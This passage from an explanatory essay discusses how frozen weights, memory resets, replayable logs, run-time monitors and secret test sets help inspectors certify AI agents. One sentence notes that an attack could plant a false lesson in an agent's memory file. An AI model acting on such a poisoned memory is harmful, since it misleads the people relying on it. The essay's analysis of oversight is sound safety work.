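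At that rate, a model with 12 billion weights could store about 43 billion bits, or 5.4 gigabytes. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion weights. Specifying one token out of 50,688 takes about 15.6 bits, so the model could memorise the next token for at most about 2.8 billion contexts, even if storing the contexts took no space. Pythia's training text contained about 300 billion tokens, so the model could have stored less than 1% of them one by one and must calculate nearly all of its responses from patterns.

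This doesn't show that any particular answer is new. Models can recite well-known passages word for word, and a model may well have stored a published safety test. An inspector who wants to know how a model handles unfamiliar cases needs cases that its developers haven't seen. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark needs unseen cases for the same reason.

### What freezing gives an inspector

Freezing the weights gives an inspector a fixed version to approve. Engineers can confirm that the version in use is the one they tested, repeat a test that gave a surprising result, and go back to an old version if a new one is worse. They can't do any of this if the weights change every day and nobody keeps copies.

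An inspector can't learn what a system ought to do from its frozen weights. Someone could run the same episode 1,000 times, get the same action each time, and still not know whether it was right. With a traditional controller, the inspector compares the response with a requirement, but nobody has written requirements for most of what a language model might do.

Memory can also bring back the problem that freezing was supposed to solve. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent have identical weights, but each keeps a file of lessons from its own work. After a month, the files differ and so does the agents' behaviour, as with the aircraft whose software learned from its own flights. A false lesson could also get into one of the files through an attack or a coincidence, and the agent would keep using it.

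Defenders of frozen systems can answer this well by freezing everything and erasing the agent's memory after each task. Each task then starts from the same state, however much the agent adapts during a task. If the agent completes 3,000 independent tasks without a serious error, engineers can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors on tasks of that kind is below about 0.1%. If its memory carries over, the 3,000 tasks are more like one long episode, and this calculation no longer applies.

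A reset at the end of each task also erases any false lesson the agent has learned, whereas a bad change to the weights stays until someone notices it. If the operator has recorded the inputs and the random choices, investigators can replay an accident exactly. They can also change one observation, such as by removing a road sign, and see whether the agent would have acted differently. The defenders can add that nobody needs to specify everything the agent might do if a short list of permitted actions or a run-time monitor keeps it from doing serious harm.

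This seems the best way to use such models where a mistake could kill someone, but it makes them less useful. An agent whose memory is wiped every morning can't remember that a customer's machine has an unusual fault. Restricting memory may also considerably reduce ability within a single task. ARC Prize can read the notes that GPT-6 Astra writes in the standard set-up, but it can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves between moves. If a regulator insisted on memory that inspectors can read, the expected score on these games would drop from 99.9% to 62.7%.

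An authority can still test how well a frozen system adapts, and freezing makes the test more useful because the result stays valid for as long as that version and its software remain in use. The authority could keep a secret collection of unfamiliar situations, as the ARC Prize Foundation does, and replace them as they become known. The foundation can score its games automatically because each has a definite way to win. An authority scoring a robotaxi on scenes that nobody had planned for would first have to get people to agree on what the car should have done in each one.
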